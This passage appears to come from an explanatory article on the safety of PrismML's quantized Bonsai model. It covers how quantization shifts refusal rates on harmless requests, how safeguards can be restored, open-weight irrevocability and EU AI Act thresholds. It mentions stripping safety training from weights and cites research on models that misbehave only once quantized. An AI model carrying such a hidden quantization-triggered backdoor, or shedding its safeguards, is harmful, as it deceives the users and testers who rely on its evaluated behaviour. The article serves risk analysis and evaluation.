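Averages can hide these changes. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models refused an average of 18.6% of 250 harmless requests at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5 0.5B and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

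None of these studies covers ternary weights. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) goes down to two bits, but only with methods that convert a finished model without retraining it. Bonsai has a larger rounding error than the models in all four studies, and unlike them, it was probably trained further by PrismML to repair the damage. If that training consisted mostly of mathematics and code, it may have done little to restore refusals. Training an agent to keep going after a failure might even make it less willing to refuse. But distillation from the base model would tend to restore refusals if the training text included requests that the base model refuses.

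Developers can also restore refusals while quantizing a model, using the method described in *Q-realign* (2026). In the paper's example, this took less than 40 minutes on one RTX 4090 for a 7B model that had lost its safeguards through fine-tuning.

PrismML's November announcement gives no results for refusals or prompt injection, and refers readers to the technical paper for details of its evaluation. The closest test it reports is τ³-Bench, which covers customer service and on which version 2.5 did about as well as the base model. That is mildly reassuring, but following a refund policy is very different from refusing to help with a serious crime, and the customer in the test doesn't hide instructions in the company's records.

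A basic comparison of version 2.5 with the full-precision base model would take little compute. Kaya's 400 prompts, with replies of at most 128 tokens, were enough to detect a ten-point change. At PrismML's reported speed on an RTX 4090, version 2.5 could write that many replies in about four minutes with thinking turned off. The base model would need a larger machine, and someone would have to judge the replies.

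### What nobody can take back

Once people have downloaded Bonsai, PrismML cannot monitor requests to their copies, close an abuser's account, correct a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model, as a cloud provider could. The Apache licence's permissions are irrevocable, and copies spread fast. The day after version 2.5 was released, Local Model Watch was already describing a copy from another publisher, AtomicChat.

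For many users, running the model locally is the main attraction. A hospital or law firm can keep the exact version it tested, without worrying that a provider will change it or read its requests. Researchers can examine the weights and run experiments that a cloud service wouldn't allow. The hipfire project converted PrismML's July model to its own format and published a list of six changes, because the licence requires anyone who distributes modified files to state that they changed them.

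Kaya points out that anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safety training directly, and used a copy of each model with that training removed to write the compliant openings in the experiment. So even perfectly preserved refusals would protect mainly against careless use and mistakes in products built on the model, and wouldn't stop a determined criminal.

Modified copies also put the people who download them at risk. According to Kaya, earlier research showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves once someone quantizes it. Testing the full-precision version would not reveal the problem. Downloading from PrismML's page avoids tampering by other publishers, though users still have to trust PrismML and Alibaba.

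Policy researchers disagree about how much these risks should limit open release. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that the risks may outweigh the benefits for some highly capable models, because developers cannot undo a release. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. Both publications appeared before 6 GB models could fix most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified.

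Bonsai adds to the misuse risk already posed by its base model mainly because it runs on computers that can't hold the larger model. The base model was already public and is more capable, so a person who misuses Bonsai instead gets a somewhat weaker agent.

### Whether the EU's rules apply to PrismML

Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based, must, among other things, prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirements unless they pose what the law calls systemic risk, but their providers must still adopt the policy and publish the summary.

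Compressing another company's model doesn't automatically make PrismML a provider. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a change significant if it used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³ operations.

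Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so PrismML would reach the lower limit after:

(10²³ / 3) / (6 × 27 billion) ≈ 200 billion tokens

That is about eight times as many as RadixArk used in its reinforcement learning run for DaisyRose. The other limit is probably far higher. If Alibaba trained Qwen3.8 27B on 36 trillion tokens, the figure it gave for the Qwen3 generation, PrismML would have to train on 12 trillion to reach it. PrismML very likely falls below that, but outsiders don't know how much it trained, so they can't tell whether it exceeds the lower limit. Even if it does, its duties would cover only its own modification, and it would have to publish a summary of the data it used for retraining.
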